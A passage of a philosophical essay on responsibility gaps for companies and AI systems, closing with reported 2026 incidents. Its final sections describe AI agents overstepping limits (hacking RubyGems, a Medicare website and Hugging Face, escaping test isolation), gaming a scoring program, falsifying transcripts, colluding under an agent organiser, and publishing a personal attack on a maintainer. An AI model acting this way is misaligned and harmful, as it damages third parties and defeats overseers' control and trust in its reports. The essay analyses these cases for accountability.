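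List discusses a referee's worry that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do. He answers that the company as a whole must respond, but the mechanism doesn't matter. A machine could therefore be conversable too, if some other mechanism made it respond to moral reasons. The dead man's newsletter has no such mechanism. It ranks stories by clicks, and an argument about fairness would not change the ranking. We can imagine a successor that reads complaints, compares them with inspectors' reports and withdraws stories it judges unfair. It could do all this without an owner, and lacking one would not stop it from meeting List's moral agency condition, which concerns only what a system can do.

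It would be hard to tell whether the successor met the condition. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, pointed out that chatbots often invent explanations when challenged about their mistakes, and that people do this too. A fluent account of why libel is wrong is therefore weak evidence, whether it comes from a program or a person. List asks for judgements that guide what the agent does, so it would be better evidence if the program held back the next unchecked accusation even though it lost clicks by doing so.

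A program can meet the knowledge condition more easily in one way, because it can read more of the web in an hour than an employee can in a year. But a company also learns things when its employees answer the telephone, hear gossip and ask awkward questions. If replies to the newsletter go to a mailbox the program cannot open, it lacks reasonable access to the fact that its story was false. A living owner could connect the mailbox, but an ownerless system has nobody to do that or to repair its code when websites change their format, so it may gradually lose access to information it once had.

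A program that has the power to withdraw a story controls the outcome more directly than a company does, because a company needs a person to withdraw it, and that person can refuse or forget. An ownerless program may have more control than one with an owner, since no owner can overrule it. It is less clear whether a program that always picks the story with the most expected clicks is choosing between its options in the sense that blame requires.

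So if List has described the three conditions correctly, a machine could meet them all without people inside it, although every ordinary company meets them through its people. Bhargava and Velasquez object that the reasons for blaming companies concern those people. List doesn't need those reasons, because his test for any candidate is whether it has the required capacities. But then companies support his case less than the parallel suggests. They show that something other than a single human being can be responsible, but they rely on human judgement, which a machine would have to replace.

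Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, ties AI responsibility even more closely to groups. He argues that anyone who treats an AI system as a responsible moral agent ends up understanding it as a responsible collective, while anyone who doesn't is left with the problem of many hands. In the journal version, *Uncovering the gap* (2025), which of these two problems we face also depends on the idea of AI agency we start from. This account suits a hospital system with dozens of developers and users, but it is an awkward fit for a program that one man wrote and left running. His program depended on other people's code and computers, but that doesn't make those people part of a collective with him.

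### Judging its own aims

Some scholars of international relations treat states as moral agents, but not today's machines. A state can look back on a war, conclude that it was unjust and change its rules for going to war. These scholars would similarly require a machine to examine the aims and rules its programmers gave it and revise them for reasons of its own. A missile-defence system may find and fire at targets without anyone's approval, but it can't evaluate whether it should fire, so it remains a tool of whoever deployed it.

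The newsletter program fails this test. It revises its rules for choosing stories, but only to get more clicks, and it can't evaluate whether clicks are worth having. But the test may be too strict as a general requirement. Many people never examine the values they grew up with, and we still blame them when they lie. List requires only that an agent can judge its choices and act on that judgement. A program that could recognise a libel and decline to send it might meet this requirement without examining or changing its basic aims.

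### Aims that someone else put there

In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, the robot Klara looks after a sick girl. Klara comes to believe that a construction machine is causing the illness, and that she can destroy the machine only by giving up some of the fluid that keeps her working, which would make her worse at caring for the girl. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that Klara isn't responsible for whatever she decides, because the beliefs and desires behind her decision come from her designers.

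Courtenage compares designing a machine to covertly manipulating a person. Suppose a man will let a woman do anything that hurts his enemy, and will step in only if she tries something harmless. She may still be to blame for what she does, because she may really want to do it. But if he secretly plants the wish to hurt his enemy in her mind, so that she can't conceive of doing anything else, she isn't to blame. Courtenage thinks design is like the second case, because it settles what a machine will seek as well as what it can do.

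Companies also have designers, since their founders write down a purpose and a set of procedures, and a university's donors may restrict its buildings to teaching. Courtenage thinks companies can't use the excuse because their members bring in beliefs and desires from outside the design. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its directors care about rivers, whatever the founders had in mind. Engineers can also rewrite a machine, but they aren't part of it, so in his view their freedom doesn't count as the machine's.

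Bhargava and Velasquez used a similar comparison, with an evil neuroscientist, to argue that a company has an excuse because its members control it. Courtenage reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the members' freedom leaves the company without an excuse. His account describes an ordinary boardroom better, but it also implies that a company run entirely by software would stop being responsible when its last human member left, even if its decisions barely changed.

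Courtenage argues that adding randomness wouldn't free a machine, since the designer would have decided to include it. Letting the machine rewrite its own code wouldn't free it either, he argues, because it would judge every change by standards that came from the original design. But a woman who questions what her parents taught her also has to begin with standards she got from them and her teachers. If this made her standards somebody else's, nobody would be responsible for anything.

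He allows exceptions. A robot told only to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from the happy people it met, might be so loosely designed that it was free enough to be responsible. He doesn't say how loose the design has to be. If he allows this, though, machines differ from people in how much others have shaped them, and future machines could turn out to be responsible or not.

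List's evolved programs create a further difficulty. Suppose an engineer wrote one program and unsteered artificial evolution produced another with identical code. Courtenage's argument excuses the first program but not the second, because nobody planted the second one's aims. Yet both would do the same things for the same reasons, so it is hard to believe that only one could be to blame. What a program can do with its aims seems to matter more than where it got them. The newsletter program can do very little with its aims, and that would be enough to excuse it even if nobody had designed it.

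### Nothing to lose

Vallor and Vierkant have a different reason for thinking that blaming machines is pointless. They put little weight on control and knowledge, because psychologists have found that humans are short of both. Hunger, tiredness and prejudice influence people's choices without their noticing, and the reasons people give afterwards are often made up. We still hold one another responsible, and Vallor and Vierkant follow philosophers who justify this on the grounds that people who expect blame, and who have to answer to those they hurt, become better at responding to moral reasons.

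This works only if each side can hurt the other. A careless driver who meets the parents of a child he has injured may feel guilt, dread their anger and drive differently afterwards. Software has no feelings, so anger cannot affect it in this way. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap, and they think it often extends to the humans involved, because large organisations spread the work so widely that few employees have to face a victim.

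But companies don't feel guilt either, and customers still boycott them. Courtenage suggests that a boycott turns customers' anger into something a company can react to. The newsletter program could react too, and might learn to avoid stories like the false one if readers cancelled their subscriptions over it. However, it would react the same way if they left out of boredom. Someone in a company can tell whether customers left because they were wronged, and may be ashamed. According to Courtenage, the philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks that a responsible agent must be able to feel that it will do wrong, and that a company can feel this only through its human members.

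Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, reply that one kind of blame doesn't depend on whether its target can suffer. They describe a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a narrow lane and runs the man over because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. A self-driving taxi does the same thing for the same reason. We call the driver ruthless because his act shows that he doesn't care about what is right, and they argue that we can literally call the taxi ruthless too.

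On this theory, caring about what is right means desiring it for its own sake. An agent can be blamed in this way when its lack of that desire explains what it did. Blaming the agent means thinking badly of it morally and disapproving of its conduct, without punishing it or demanding an answer. This can still do some good even if the taxi learns nothing from it, because it lets people protest, show which standards they hold and start talking about what went wrong.

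A kettle has no desire for what is right either, so something else must make the taxi a fit target for blame. Probably it is that the taxi detected the man and took into account that nobody would find out. The newsletter program had no information that the story was false or that it would close a restaurant, so it is more like the kettle. Altehenger and colleagues also accept that their argument doesn't close the responsibility gap if the gap is about whom to punish or who must explain. If a program like the taxi had harmed the restaurateur, she could have rightly called it ruthless, but she still wouldn't have received an apology.

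### Whether blaming the machine would let people off

Noel Sharkey, a critic of legal personhood for robots, has said that manufacturers who ask for it are trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List replies that even if AI systems were legal persons, the people who make and run them would still be responsible for the parts they played, just as directors and managers are when their company is a legal person.

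List's description of responsibility gaps makes his reply harder to accept. In the cases he describes, the humans' combined responsibility falls short of what the harm seems to call for, as though the machine would take on the remainder. But a person's blame doesn't shrink when others contribute too, even if one of them is a robot. If blame were a fixed sum, an engineer could reduce her share by building a machine that could bear more.

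A responsible machine could reduce human blame in another way. Suppose the owner had left his newsletter to an experienced editor, and she had printed the false story. We would blame her, and probably not him, because he had good reason to trust her. If a program had spent years checking accusations and correcting its mistakes, he might have had equally good reason to trust the program. The evidence he had when he left it running would then excuse him, whether or not the program was itself to blame. The man who hands his drunk friend a loaded gun has no such excuse, although the friend is a responsible agent. The newsletter's owner had no such excuse in the actual case either, because he had only seen his program try to attract clicks.

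## Whether the people acting in a company can always be found and blamed

If a publishing company had printed the false story about the restaurant, the restaurateur could have asked who was behind it. The contrast between companies and AI systems depends on the assumption that there would be an answer, since a company acts only through people. But she would want both a name and a good reason to blame that person, and she might get only one. A guilty saboteur in the newsroom may be impossible to find, even if the company can easily name the innocent clerk who sent the file to the printer.

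### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about government, where many officials contribute to each policy in many ways. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, quote his conclusion that it is "difficult even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result. If he is right, better records would not solve the problem, because an investigator could list everyone who contributed to a decision and still not know whom to blame.

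Britain's National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients although it knew the risk, and the state then covered this up. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, points out that doctors, managers and politicians all made mistakes, including poor licensing and buying decisions, failures to assess risk and failures to investigate. He thinks many of them may each bear only a little responsibility, because they contributed little, worked under pressure or did not fully understand what was happening.

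Pressure and ignorance can be good excuses. A small contribution is a weaker excuse, because someone who did very little may still have been able to stop the harm.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call conclusions like Thompson's "too quick". They think we can settle responsibility one person at a time by asking two questions about anyone who can tell right from wrong and act on a plan. The first is whether she causally contributed to the outcome, and the second is whether she had a reasonable alternative that would have made her less likely to contribute.

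Under their test, a person causally contributed to an outcome if her action was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce it. In the earlier case, 1,000 people take a bribe to vote for publishing a false story, and only 501 votes are needed, so no single vote makes a difference. But any 501 of the votes would have been enough, and each vote is a necessary part of some such group. Every voter therefore contributed to the story's publication, and since each could have voted no, all 1,000 are responsible.

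### A verdict that no judge reached

Pettit's argument for a shortfall of responsibility is harder to answer, because in his cases nobody votes for the outcome. One such case is the three partners in the estate agency, who showed a house that each of them thought unsafe. The original example of this discursive dilemma concerns a court, and *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) sets it out as follows.

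Three judges must decide whether a man is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable only if he did what he is accused of, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

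The man wins by three votes to none if the judges vote on the verdict, but loses if they derive it from their votes on the three questions. A different voting rule would not remove the difficulty altogether. List explains that a democratic group cannot always follow the majority on each of several connected questions and still hold consistent views.

Suppose the court derives its verdict from the three questions. Pettit infers that no judge is responsible for the verdict, because every judge opposed it. If the verdict is wrong and ruins the man, individual responsibility falls short of what the harm seems to call for. Braham and van Hees call this shortfall the problem of no hands. Pettit thinks the court itself must bear the rest of the responsibility. List agrees with Pettit that groups can be responsible, but only if they meet the conditions for responsibility themselves, and he says the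 same of AI systems.

Braham and van Hees deny that the court's case contains a gap. Every question in the table passed by two votes to one, so any judge could have changed the verdict alone. If Judge 1 had said that the man did not do it, for example, the majority would have voted no on that question and the man would have won. That would have meant voting against her own opinion, which Pettit assumes she could not reasonably do. Braham and van Hees think she could, and that she is therefore responsible for the verdict.

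Their reply works better for companies than for courts. A judge has a duty to answer each legal question honestly, even when misstating her view of the facts would get the result she prefers. A company director has no duty to answer three questions and then stay silent, so she can object, as the partners in the estate agency can, once she sees the decision her answers lead to.

List offers another way to resist Braham and van Hees by comparing a company's members to the parts of a person's body. A person's muscles and visual cortex contribute to her actions, but the actions are hers. In the same way, he argues, a company's actions depend on its members but are not the members' actions. He allows that managers who carry out a decision, directors who authorise it and founders who designed the company may all be to blame for their own parts in it. If List is right, finding the people through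 whom a company acted is not the same as finding who did it. But we expect directors to refuse to take part in actions they think are wrong, which muscles cannot do.

### The price of leaving no gaps

It would help people like the restaurateur if companies had rules that always left someone responsible. Braham and van Hees prove that such rules come at a price. Their theorem uses three properties of a decision procedure:

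- A procedure is *complete* if it can never leave a responsibility void, which is a feature of the outcome for which nobody is responsible.
- It is *uniform* if everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is responsible for the same features. Otherwise responsibility is fragmented.
- It is *dictatorial* if one person can force any possible outcome, whatever the others do.

By the theorem, a procedure that is complete and uniform must be dictatorial. So in any group where nobody has all the power, responsibility will sometimes be missing or fragmented.

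A responsibility void can arise when two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to the station and the other to a café, and neither could have known which was the better guess. Each is responsible for where he went, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because no choice open to him would have made it less likely.

Fragmentation is easier to see in a hiring committee. The candidates are Ben and Alice, who study voting rules, and Charlie, a statistician who works on economic data. The three members each vote for a different candidate, and the chair's vote breaks the tie in favour of Ben.

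| | Voted for | Responsible for hiring a man? | Responsible for hiring an expert on voting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ben | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Alice | No | Yes |
| Third member | Charlie | Yes | No |

The second member is not responsible for the choice of a man, because voting for Alice was the best she could do to prevent it. But she is responsible for the choice of a voting expert, because she could have made it less likely by supporting Charlie. All three members contributed to the appointment, but they are responsible for different aspects of it.

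This theorem shows that some combination of choices will produce a void or fragmentation, but it does not show how likely that combination is, so it is not evidence that companies often leave nobody to blame. It also counts almost anything as a feature of the outcome, including whether the new lecturer is bald, although Braham and van Hees add that the proof does not need every such feature. Under the theorem, a company can still avoid voids entirely by accepting fragmentation, as Braham and van Hees recommend.

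Fragmented responsibility would be a nuisance for the restaurateur but not a disaster. The publisher might tell her that the reporter is responsible for the accusation and the lawyer for failing to check it. She could then blame each of them for a different fault, but would have to judge for herself which was worse.

### Who could have prevented it

In two papers, Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov use a stricter test. They count someone as responsible for a bad outcome only if she had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. There is then a gap when no one had such an option, and diffusion when two or more people each had one.

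*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes how responsibility gaps can arise even when people act one after another and know what the others have done. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support him. Suppose he is innocent and the board turns him down. The governor can no longer save him, and the board could not have been sure of saving him because the governor might have refused. So neither is responsible for his death under a definition that holds someone responsible only if they could have made sure of preventing the outcome.

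Jiang and Naumov then ask how hard it is to check a set of rules for gaps before anything goes wrong. For every bad outcome, one must check whether some person had an option that would have prevented it for every later choice the others could make. Logicians classify such questions by how often they switch between "every" and "some". Checking for gaps belongs to a class called Π3, and checking for diffusion belongs to a simpler class, Π2. Jiang and Naumov prove that each question is as hard as any in its class, and computer scientists generally believe that no quick method can solve all such questions. Surprisingly, checking that rules produce neither gaps nor diffusion is only as hard as checking for diffusion.

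One can check for gaps quickly by going through a table of everything that could happen, but for thirty people with two options each, that table has over a billion entries. A company's lawyers may still be able to find out whether its procedures leave gaps, because the proof concerns the worst cases and most companies have simpler rules. But nobody should expect a general test that can certify any organisation as free of gaps.

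Jiang and Naumov argue in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) that even if nobody could have been sure of preventing a harm, someone may have been able to ensure that somebody would be responsible if it happened. If the clemency board had supported the prisoner, either he would have lived or the governor would have been responsible for his death. The board is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which they call second-order responsibility. They prove that if a fixed number of people each act once, in turn, and could together have avoided the harm, someone is always responsible at some order no higher than the number of people.

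Their example from academic life is closer to how companies work. If a reviewer ignores a paper that a conference chair assigned to him, he is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigned the paper, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair has second-order responsibility. Managers often fail this way, and blaming them seems fair.

However, someone can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind and broke his neck. In the model of this accident, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the crash, but the uncle could have by driving on. The definition therefore makes the uncle responsible for his own injury, although he was trying to obey the law. A proof that someone always could have prevented a harm or a gap does not show that she should have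 foreseen it.

Under this definition, the responsible party may not be human, since Jiang and Naumov allow agents to include AI systems. In the newsletter's case, the responsible party is the dead man, who could have arranged for his program to stop when he died.

### The ferry and the prosecutors

In March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It flooded and capsized, killing 193 people. Pettit and List both use the disaster as an example of a shortfall of individual responsibility. An official inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very bad safety standards. A commentator whom List quotes wrote that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. Yet no court convicted anyone. List thinks the law in effect treated the deaths as though a natural disaster had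 caused them.

But investigators easily identified the people involved. The assistant bosun, who should have closed the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer did not make sure they were shut, and the captain sailed without checking. Managers on shore had earlier turned down captains' requests for a light on the bridge that would show whether the doors were closed.

In 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. At the trial in 1990, the judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter. But English law required the prosecution to show that somebody senior enough to count as the company's controlling mind was personally guilty of it, and the judge decided the evidence did not show this. He directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, and the prosecution dropped the case against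 the other two.

The trial failed because the law required one senior person to be guilty of the whole crime. Its failure does not show that everyone was morally innocent. A manager who refuses to pay for a warning light may be to blame for the deaths that follow, even if a jury could not convict him of manslaughter. List is aware of this, and assumes only for the sake of argument that no individual did wrong. Braham and van Hees mention the ferry as a case in which a responsibility void would let "culpable managers off the hook". But if the managers were culpable, there was no void in Braham and van Hees's sense.

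The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied about 300 cases between 2001 and 2014 in which US federal prosecutors suspected a company of a crime and settled with it instead of taking it to trial. The company usually pays a penalty and promises to reform in such a settlement. Prosecutors charged individual officers or employees in only about a third of these cases.

In the other two thirds, a company paid for conduct that some of its people must have carried out, but none of them was prosecuted. Prosecutors have many reasons not to charge someone, so this does not prove that the people in companies cannot be found, as critics of companies may believe. The person may live abroad, the evidence may suggest that they knew what was going on without proving it beyond reasonable doubt, or prosecutors may be content with the company's money. Some employees were no doubt innocent because each of them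 knew only part of what was happening. Garrett's figures do not separate these reasons, so they cannot be used to measure how often someone was to blame.

The figures still weaken the contrast with AI systems. If a company almost always had someone who could be found and blamed, we would expect more than a third of these settlements to come with charges against individuals. A victim of corporate crime may get a payment from the company and nothing from any of the people in it. The restaurateur would be in roughly the same position if a court seized the newsletter's bank account.

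### Companies with fewer people in them

Every company discussed so far in this section has had people at each step, but companies are increasingly giving AI systems work that employees used to do. Storrs-Fox calls an organisation with both human and AI members a mixed group, and asks when such a group can be to blame.

He thinks an agent can be to blame only if it has some grasp of moral matters, and that this is why we don't blame a dog for dirtying the carpet. A company has this grasp through its human members, who can, for example, see that it has been cutting corners and hire more safety inspectors. It doesn't lose this grasp when AI systems replace some of these people. But he argues that the company is to blame for a particular action only if it could have applied its moral grasp to that action, which requires humans to have played an appropriate role in bringing the action about.

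The bank that leaves its mortgage decisions to a program may employ hundreds of thoughtful people in its branches, but if none of them had any part in the program's refusals, their thoughtfulness would not make the bank blameworthy for those refusals. Storrs-Fox postpones the question of exactly which roles humans must fill. Choosing the program, testing it and reading complaints about it all seem like good candidates, although none of them involves a person at the moment the program refuses a mortgage.

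Storrs-Fox argues that the humans in a mixed group may not form a smaller group that can be blamed on its own. A firm's left-handed employees have no goals and make no decisions as a group, and that would not change if AI systems replaced all their right-handed colleagues. He concludes that we often have reason to let AI systems act only as members of mixed groups, so that there is a group to hold responsible for what they do. The dead man's newsletter would break this rule because no humans work on it.

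In 2014 Bayern described how an American limited liability company might lose all its people under existing law. A woman sets up a company and becomes its only member, or owner. She signs an operating agreement, the company's private rulebook, which requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. Then she gives up her membership. If the company continues to exist, the program can use it to own property and sign contracts, although the law has never recognised the program as a person.

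The obvious objection is that the company would not last long, because a model statute on which many states have based their laws dissolves a company after 90 days without a member. Bayern answers that the operating agreement can override this rule, because it is not among those the statute says an agreement may not change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about the legal status of AI systems, doubts that company law offers a workable way around the need for members. A judge could well agree with him, since legislators probably wanted to give an heir or a buyer time to step in, not to let companies continue indefinitely without members.

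Even if Bayern is right about the law, a memberless company would still have some people connected to it. American states require such a company to name a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. If the company published the false story, the restaurateur could therefore find somebody, but that might be a clerk at a firm that accepts papers for thousands of companies, who would know nothing about the story. The restaurateur would do better to look for the founder, who chose to leave the company running with nobody in charge and, unlike the newsletter's owner, may still be alive to explain why.

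### People who work for a machine

AI systems can also hire people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a website called RentAHuman where AI agents advertise small jobs. In February 2026, one agent offered to pay somebody to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. That agent was acting for someone, but Krook thinks agents could use similar sites to commit crimes their users never asked for. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to make him lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires some people to register a company and others to organise meetings, and none of them need to know what the scheme is for.

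Criminal law has long dealt with people who unknowingly help commit a crime. In an old English case that Krook cites, a man called Saunders poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate some of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife, because she did not know about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and courts hold the person who used her responsible instead.

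If an AI system with no principal had planned the poisoning, a court would find nobody behind the wife to hold responsible. Everyone would know that she carried out the act, but she would not be to blame. This is the reverse of the usual complaint about companies, that some people are guilty but nobody can say who they are.

It also creates a danger for the innocent. Krook points out that when the user behind an agent is unknown, the police may be able to identify only the person the agent hired, and they will have a strong incentive to find a way to hold her responsible. Sometimes they would be right to. A man who accepts a large fee to carry a sealed bag across a border, and takes care not to ask what is in it, has little excuse. But a person does not deserve more blame because no one else can be found.

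Krook asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired person would be criminally liable in each of five situations. His twenty answers are one clear yes, nine noes, and ten that depend on what the person knew or intended. He takes this as evidence of a responsibility gap. But five of the answers concern the AI agent, which the law cannot convict, and if one party is guilty of a crime, the innocence of the other three does not create a gap. His best evidence is the pyramid scheme, where it is possible that neither the user nor anyone the agent hired knew there was a crime.

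Suppose the dead man's newsletter used its savings to hire a courier to push printed copies of the false story under every door on the restaurateur's street. The newsletter would then have acted through a person, so having a person carry out the act cannot be what makes companies different from AI systems. The courier could have turned down the job, but she would have had no reason to, and nobody at the newsletter could have told her what the story was based on.

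An employee of a publishing company is usually better placed to question a story. He can ask where it came from, tell his editor that he doesn't believe it, and expect somebody to listen. The remaining contrast holds for companies whose employees have the information and authority to question what they are doing, and it weakens as a company gives them less of either, as with the clerk who has ninety seconds for each mortgage file. A well-run mixed group, in which someone checks every accusation before the program can publish it, may leave people better able to take responsibility than a traditional newspaper that employed no one to check its stories.

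The contrast also holds better for what happens after a harm than for the harm itself. Even if everyone at the publishing company was blameless when the story went out, because they had all relied on a forged inspector's report, somebody there has to open the restaurateur's letter of complaint. That person, like a living owner of the newsletter, will be to blame if they ignore it.

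## Whether any AI system has yet acted with no one behind it

The dead man's newsletter is an invented case, but in 2026 several real AI systems did things to strangers that nobody had asked them to do, and the press called them rogue agents. A rogue agent may still have an owner, just as an estate agent who lets a client's house to his friends without permission still has a client. To find out whether any of these systems acted for no one, we have to ask who started each system, what that person or company wanted from it, and who came forward afterwards.

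### The agent that attacked a programmer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free code library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, proposed a small change to make Matplotlib slightly faster. The software developer Simon Willison thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated. Crab and lobster emoji on the account's profile suggested that the agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat, files and other programs so that it can work on its own. Shambaugh rejected the change.

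The agent then published an article attacking him. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had gone through his past contributions, built a story of hypocrisy out of them and accused him of selfishness. For a while Shambaugh was in much the same position as the restaurateur. He could see that the program was still active on GitHub, but nobody had claimed it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he called it "an AI agent of unknown ownership" and thought the article was meant to shame him into accepting the code.

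In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously. He said he had set up the agent as a social experiment, to see whether it could contribute to open-source projects without human help. The Decoder reports that he apologised to Shambaugh and claimed he had neither commissioned the article nor read it before it appeared.

So the agent had a principal all along, though he gave no name and Shambaugh could not identify him. If his account is true, the agent went beyond what he had authorised. The account is hard to check, because someone who had ordered the attack would also have reason to deny it.

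Even if the agent's operator is telling the truth, not having read the article is a poor excuse, because he chose not to read what the agent published so that he could see what it would do unsupervised. He has a better excuse if he could not have foreseen that a program for improving code would attack someone personally. Shambaugh himself called the case the first of its kind, and people once said something similar about the programmer whose worm spread across the Internet. Anyone who repeats the experiment now will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen such an attack.

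Shambaugh got an explanation and an apology, neither of which the restaurateur can expect. But Shambaugh doesn't know the operator's name, so he can't sue or find out whether the operator has started another agent.

### Three attacks by agents under test

In the other three incidents, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing its own agents, so it was their developer, operator and principal at once. The victims could not know this when the attacks happened.

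RubyGems is a service from which programmers download code written in Ruby. On 11 May 2026, new accounts began appearing there every two or three minutes and uploading hundreds of files. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that RubyGems had to close registration for four days. The agents also tried to steal users' login credentials. It is unclear whether they succeeded, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*.

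OpenAI had told these agents to fill in spreadsheets and write reports, and they were using RubyGems to fetch web pages they couldn't reach directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* notes that much of what they collected came from British local government sites and was already public, which puzzled researchers at the time.

Nobody publicly connected the attack with OpenAI until four months later, on 11 September, when researchers from the non-profit Nightingale Collective published their reasons for doing so. Hundreds of the uploads had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. The agents had also fetched some of the same files as another group of agents that had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI had already admitted that those agents were its own. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, and said it was for "benign tasks".

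The researchers understood that OpenAI had never told RubyGems about the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, argues that if so, OpenAI either could not work out from its own records what its agents had done, or knew and decided to say nothing. He thinks both are bad. If OpenAI knew, it is to blame for its silence, even if it was not to blame for the attack. Not knowing would excuse it only if it had taken reasonable care to find out, and it had started thousands of agents whose work it could have checked.

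It matters when OpenAI knew, because two more attacks followed. The first was on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament, sets out what happened next:

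- **19 June.** After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent breaks into the Medicare site and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after searching through billions of past test and training runs.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emails a mailbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there notices the message until the following afternoon.
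- **15 September.** The agency confirms the weakness in its system and takes the site offline.
- **19 September.** The prime minister's office learns of the breach.

The public learned of the incident on 24 September, more than three months after it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The harm seems to have been small. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the non-public material consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

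OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that this had been a mistake. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that the company had by then told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

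Official findings so far contain little about blame. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach and announced plans for new laws, but it did not publish the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had opened no criminal investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI maintains that the breach was unintentional. That is probably true, but people can still be at fault for harm they did not intend.

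### Seven hundred agents and one organiser

The third attack was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and some had accidentally received impossible tasks. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, although their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

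METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim.

The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison, OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was also affected, apparently unaware that the 700 attacking agents were its own. OpenAI began to make the connection on 19 July.

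One agent did much of the organising, sending hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which passed work on in turn. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this organiser. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One might argue that such an agent was no longer working for OpenAI, since it was taking instructions from another program that had no authority to give them.

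But the organiser was also one of OpenAI's agents, trying to pass OpenAI's test. If a clerk talks his colleagues into falsifying their sales figures, they all still work for the same employer. The agents' scheme does make it harder to say who is to blame, because nobody at OpenAI chose the target or knew that the agents were talking to one another.

Even roughly complete records may not settle such questions, because they may contain falsehoods and be too large for a person to read. Information Age reports that by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search about 50 petabytes of its records. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts it received, and it says those agents are often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents under test had falsified small parts of what they did.

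### Doing the job by forbidden means

OpenAI said of the Medicare case that its models "took actions we did not intend". That is plausible, but the AI agent may still have been acting for someone. Suppose the woman selling her house asks her estate agent what the house next door sold for, and he breaks into a rival's office to look it up. She didn't authorise the burglary, but he committed it to answer her question, so he was still acting for her in a way that he wasn't when he let her house to his friends and kept the rent.

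The agents at RubyGems and the Medicare site were like the burglar. OpenAI wanted reports and spending figures, and the agents were getting them. The American Law Institute's rule for employees supports the same conclusion, because it depends on whether the employee means to serve the employer. Whether a program can intend anything is debatable, but these programs were plainly carrying out their assigned work. Calling them "escaped", Leibo and colleagues' term, would suggest more independence than they showed.

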